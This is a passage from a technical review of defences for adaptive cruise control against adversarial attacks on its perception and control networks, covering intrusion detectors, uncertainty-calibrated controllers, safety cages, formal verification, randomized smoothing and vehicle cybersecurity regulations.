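Berdich and Groza used their crash simulations to work out how many false messages a detector may miss. For ACC, they proposed a miss rate of no more than 20%, which looks too generous because 20% was enough to cause a collision. One published detector they cite missed up to 47% of messages in certain attacks, and another missed almost half in a slow replay attack.

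The 20% limit applies to random values spread over time. A sustained falsification can do harm at a lower miss rate if the missed messages are consecutive, so the delay before the first alarm also matters. *TRACER*'s delay of 8.7 seconds would be short enough for a follower 36 m behind a lead vehicle that keeps travelling at 27 m/s, where the longest safe delay is 11.8 seconds, unless the attack also made the follower accelerate. If the lead vehicle braked, the longest safe delay would be 0.7 seconds, and *TRACER*'s alarm would come far too late. A detector that needs two seconds of data after the attack begins would also be too late.

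A faster alarm usually means more false alarms. Hossain and Moriano's neural network wrongly flagged 0.085% of normal messages. If a car received 20 speed messages per second, the network would raise a false alarm about once a minute. The tree-based detectors would raise one about every 24 seconds.

The car could wait for three alarms in a row, which takes only about 0.15 seconds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen less than once in two years of continuous driving. They are probably not independent, because an unusual but genuine situation, such as hard braking, lasts for many messages. An attacker who knew the rule could also evade it by letting a normal-looking message through after every second alarm.

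The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. In Ben Othmane and colleagues' design, the alarm stays on once raised, so a single false alarm makes the car brake until it stops, which endangers the vehicle behind. *TRACER* checks its bounds again at every step and returns to normal control when the readings are back within them. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive, but an attacker could regain influence over the car by returning the readings to the normal range.

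## What keeps the car safe if the model is fooled?

A detector can miss an attack or raise the alarm too late, so some defences limit the harm a wrong output can do. A controller can keep a larger gap when its distance estimate is uncertain, a simple rule can override the network, and a mathematical proof can show that the network never chooses a dangerous acceleration. Each still relies on a measurement of the gap, or on an assumption about how wrong that measurement can be.

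### Turning uncertainty into distance

A single network that estimates the gap from an image gives no reliable sign of how wrong it may be. A deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately on the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, built an ACC on an ensemble of three networks with different designs. Each network receives images from two front cameras and outputs a distance μᵢ and its own uncertainty σᵢ. The ensemble's distance μ is the average of the three, and its uncertainty σ comes from

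σ² = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ²

If the networks estimate 34, 36 and 38 m, each with an uncertainty of 1 m, then μ is 36 m and σ is about 1.9 m. If all three had estimated 36 m, σ would be only 1 m.

The networks learn these uncertainties without ever seeing a correct value for them, so σ has no fixed meaning. Conformal prediction gives it one by comparing it with real errors. Li and colleagues collected 10,000 further image pairs with known distances d and calculated a score for each:

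score = |μ − d| / σ

For 80% coverage, q is the 8,001st smallest score. The interval for a new image runs from μ − q·σ to μ + q·σ. If q were 1.5, the interval in the example would be 33.1 to 38.9 m.

The controller also needs the closing speed, which it calculates from the distances in two successive images. The interval for each distance has at least an 80% chance of containing the true distance. Because either interval can miss, the guarantee that both contain the true distances falls to 60%.

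A predictive controller then plans the car's accelerations for the next three seconds and replans every 0.1 seconds. It tries to keep the gap above a minimum for every distance in the interval, so a wider interval makes the car brake earlier. The interval also grows over the three seconds, because an error in closing speed adds to the gap error every second. With Li and colleagues' one-second time step, the example's margin of 2.9 m on either side would grow to about 20 m by the end. The controller often cannot keep the minimum gap across such a wide interval, so it looks for the widest one for which it can and reports the matching probability. If even the central estimate leaves no safe plan, it brakes at 6 m/s².

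In the CARLA simulator, the car started too close to the lead vehicle, braked hard and then followed it safely as it slowed. The test conditions were modest, with a minimum gap of 10 m at every speed, which is a headway of only half a second at the top speed of 20 m/s. The plan also assumes that the lead vehicle holds its speed. The images were so small that a lead vehicle 20 m or more away took up only about one pixel, so the follower in the running example, 36 m behind, would be out of useful range.

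Li and colleagues also altered the images with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. The intervals widened as the attack grew stronger, and also in heavy rain and at night. A controller needs this response, but the paper reports the attack's effect only on the distance estimates, not on driving.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the guarantee

The coverage guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the new image could just as well have been one of the calibration images. Li and colleagues met this condition by using the same map, clear midday weather and model of lead car throughout their simulations. An attacker chooses an image because the network handles it unusually badly, so the condition fails. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) likewise write that conformal prediction's guarantee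 generally depends on the kind of noise in the calibration set.

The widening under FGSM doesn't settle the matter, because that attack aimed to raise the networks' training error and not to hide the uncertainty. The controller's caution depends on the lower end of the interval, so an informed attacker would maximise

μ − q·σ

This attack raises the estimated distance while keeping the three networks in agreement. If it moved their estimates to 58, 60 and 62 m and left each network's own uncertainty at 1 m, the interval would run from 57.1 to 62.9 m, although the true gap is 36 m. Nobody has tested how hard it is to attack these three networks this way. They all learned from the same 29,580 image pairs, which probably makes them easier to mislead in the same direction.

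Calibrating on attacked images would restore the coverage guarantee for that attack at that strength, but not for other attacks or strengths. Even without an attack, 80% coverage allows one estimate in five to fall outside its interval, and because the guarantee is an average over all situations, the misses may be concentrated in the dangerous ones.

### A rule around the network

A virtual safety cage is a fixed rule that overrides a learned controller when the situation becomes dangerous. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) uses one cage for headway and one for time to collision (TTC). Each sets a minimum braking level, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

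| Headway | Minimum braking | TTC | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 s | 0 | Above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0–1.6 s | 1.0 − 0.5 · headway | 1.5–2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5 · TTC |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 1.5 − headway | 1.0–1.5 s | 2.0 − TTC |
| Up to 0.5 s | 1 | Up to 1.0 s | 1 |

The car applies the highest of three braking values, which come from the headway cage, the TTC cage and the network. In the running example, with a headway of 1.2 seconds and a TTC of 12 seconds, the headway cage sets 40% braking and the TTC cage sets none.

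Anyone can check these rules by hand, and they still apply however badly the network behaves. They suit the attack by a hostile lead vehicle, in which the sensors read correctly but the network keeps accelerating. Suppose the network holds 29 m/s behind a lead vehicle that has slowed to 12 m/s. The headway cage intervenes at a gap of about 46 m, where avoiding a crash takes steady braking of about 3.1 m/s². The slipperiest road in the team's simulations allows about 3.9 m/s², so the car can still avoid a crash, but the margin is small because the cage begins with only 20% braking.

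Kuutti and colleagues used the cages while training a car-following network by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty whenever a cage intervened. They switched the cages off for every test, so the published results don't show how well the cages protect a car when they are active. They trained a network of normal size and a small, deliberately poor one, each with and without cages. The ordinary tests consisted of 120 drives of up to five minutes, and the adversarial tests again used lead vehicles trained to cause collisions.

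| Network | Collisions in ordinary drives | Shortest headway in ordinary drives | Result against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal size, no cages in training | 0 | 1.53 s | Kept a safe distance |
| Normal size, cages in training | 0 | 1.69 s | Kept a safe distance, with a slightly longer headway |
| Small, no cages in training | 120 | 0 s (crash) | Kept crashing |
| Small, cages in training | 0 | 0.79 s | No collisions, but a much shorter headway when the lead vehicle could drive at 12–30 m/s |

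Training with cages greatly improved the small network but made little difference to the normal one. It also made training safer, since the normal network crashed 30 times while learning without cages and never with them. The results therefore support cages as a training aid. Kuutti and colleagues cite earlier work in which active cages prevented collisions after the network made unpredictable decisions.

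A cage cannot correct a false measurement because it calculates headway and TTC from the same gap and relative speed that the network uses. At 30 m/s, the headway cage stops braking once the reported gap exceeds 48 m. The camera attack on a real Lexus added an average of 15.3 m to the estimated distance, which would turn a true gap of 36 m into 51.3 m and keep the cage from braking. Like AEB, a cage needs a source of data separate from the network's.

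### Proofs about cruise controllers

Unlike testing, a proof covers every situation in a stated range. The usual method for a neural controller is reachability analysis, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes step by step. The analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as all gaps from 79 to 100 m, and calculates a set that contains every state the car could reach one time step later. It repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets includes a collision, the controller is safe from every starting state. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated sets also include states the car cannot reach.

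Verification has become fast for small networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verified a standard ACC benchmark, whose controller has five layers of 20 units, in 0.5 seconds. The other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. The proof shows that the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds while the lead vehicle brakes at about 2 m/s².

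However, the proof covers only five seconds and a narrow range of starting conditions. The lead vehicle starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts 79 to 100 m behind it at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The benchmark also sets all disturbances to zero. The running example falls outside this range because the gap is 36 m and the follower is already closing in.

A motorway journey needs a safety guarantee that lasts longer than five seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, obtained one with no time limit. Engineers first prove, without involving the network, which accelerations are safe for each gap and closing speed. A computer then checks that the network's output always stays within those limits. This check took 47 to 300 seconds for ACC. If a network fails, the tool lists every region where it does so.

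The newest result also repairs the controller. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five ACC controllers that divide the possible gaps and speeds into cells and choose one acceleration per cell. When the analysis finds a possible collision, the method searches backwards for the last point at which another action would have prevented it, then changes only the cells responsible. The mistake may have come much earlier than the collision. For example, a follower 10 m behind and closing at 15 m/s needs about 14 m to match the lead vehicle's speed, even if it brakes at 8 m/s².

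All five repaired controllers were proved never to cause a rear-end collision, for an unlimited time. The proof covers about 96% of the states in which the follower is closing in from up to 100 m and braking can still prevent a crash. Proof and repair together took about 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. For comparison, the team retrained ordinary neural networks, already trained for the same task, with an existing method that was also given only the definition of a collision. All of these networks still caused collisions, even in sampled drives.

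Both unlimited-time proofs assume that the lead vehicle never changes speed, so they establish only a weak form of safety. A follower 5 m behind and closing at 1 m/s counts as safe, because by braking at 6 m/s² it can match the lead vehicle's speed before the gap shrinks by 10 cm. At 30 m/s, a 5 m gap is a headway of 0.17 seconds, and the follower would hit a lead vehicle that braked hard. The five-second benchmark is stricter, because its lead vehicle brakes and the follower has to keep a safety distance.

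These ACC proofs all assume that the controller receives the true gap and closing speed, so they do not cover an attacker who changes the readings. Researchers could add a bounded measurement error as another unknown and require safety for every value of it. The proof would then hold only for errors within that bound. A bound large enough to include the camera attacks, which added 15 to 30 m to the estimated distance, would force the follower to stay very far back.

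### Certified smoothing for trajectory predictors

Large networks are usually too complex for this kind of proof. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. A small deliberate change to the input then has less effect because it shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

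Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, applied this to four predictors of pedestrians' paths. They call a prediction safe if its average error stays below a threshold, 2 m in one set of tests. If a share p of the noisy copies gives safe predictions, and p is above one half, the guarantee holds for every change to the input up to the size

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 0.3 m and p = 0.99, R is 0.70 m. R is a limit on the combined change to all recorded positions. If an attacker moved each of a pedestrian's eight past positions equally, the limit for each would be about 0.25 m.

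The calculation needs the pedestrian's true future path to decide which predictions are safe, so engineers can obtain the guarantee only for recordings, not while the car is driving. Bahari and colleagues offer a version closer to what a controller could use. They take the median of the noisy predictions and prove how far an attack can move it. If the attack's size equals the standard deviation of the noise, the median stays between roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy predictions. A car could plan for the worst position in that range. For models that predict several possible paths, though, their method certifies the one closest to the truth, which a car cannot identify while driving. The work also covers only pedestrians.

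For vehicles, the evidence so far is experimental. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged 20 noisy predictions from each of two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. They attacked both with physically possible changes to a vehicle's past path. They added the noise either to the recorded positions or to the vehicle's acceleration and steering, from which they recalculated the path. The table gives the average prediction error in metres for noise equivalent to 0.25 m.

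| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, German roundabouts | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | Acceleration and steering, also used in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, German roundabouts | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Acceleration and steering | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, left turns in a simulator | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
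| | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns in a simulator | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | Acceleration and steering | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Smoothing helped most where the attack had done the most damage, but there it also tripled the error on unaltered data. For Trajectron++ in the simulator, it had almost no effect. The best type of noise differed between the two predictors, so a carmaker would have to test each model separately. Schumann and colleagues leave certified guarantees for vehicles to future work. Their data contain turning and merging vehicles, which differ from a lead vehicle braking in its lane.

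### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. It must also assess and reduce the risks for each vehicle type, and test before approval that its measures work. Manufacturers often assess the risks with the ISO/SAE 21434 method described earlier.

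An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false messages from other vehicles, malicious messages on the in-vehicle network and interference with sensors. These cover several of the ways to create a false gap. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which could include a printed pattern that misleads a camera. An approval authority could ask about such patterns, but the regulation sets no test for adversarial inputs and no limit on how far they may shift a model's output.

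Emergency braking rules test performance in ordinary traffic scenes. UN Regulation No. 152, for cars and vans, requires AEB to work against other vehicles across at least the 10 to 60 km/h range. Its tests use a stationary target and one moving at 20 km/h. The system must also avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The running example, at 108 km/h, is above the required speed range.

The American standard, FMVSS No. 127, goes further. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, it requires AEB on light vehicles to work at up to about 145 km/h. In tests, the car must avoid contact at up to 80 km/h without driver braking, and at up to 100 km/h with some. In one test, the lead vehicle brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g with the follower 12 to 40 m behind. Two further tests check for false braking, one with a steel plate on the road and the other with a gap between two parked cars. The 2024 rule gave most manufacturers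 until September 2029 to comply.

Neither braking rule, as adopted, includes a test with an altered image, a false radar echo or a lead vehicle driven to exploit the follower's model. Both let the manufacturer choose the sensors, so a car can pass even if its automatic emergency braking uses the same camera as its cruise control.
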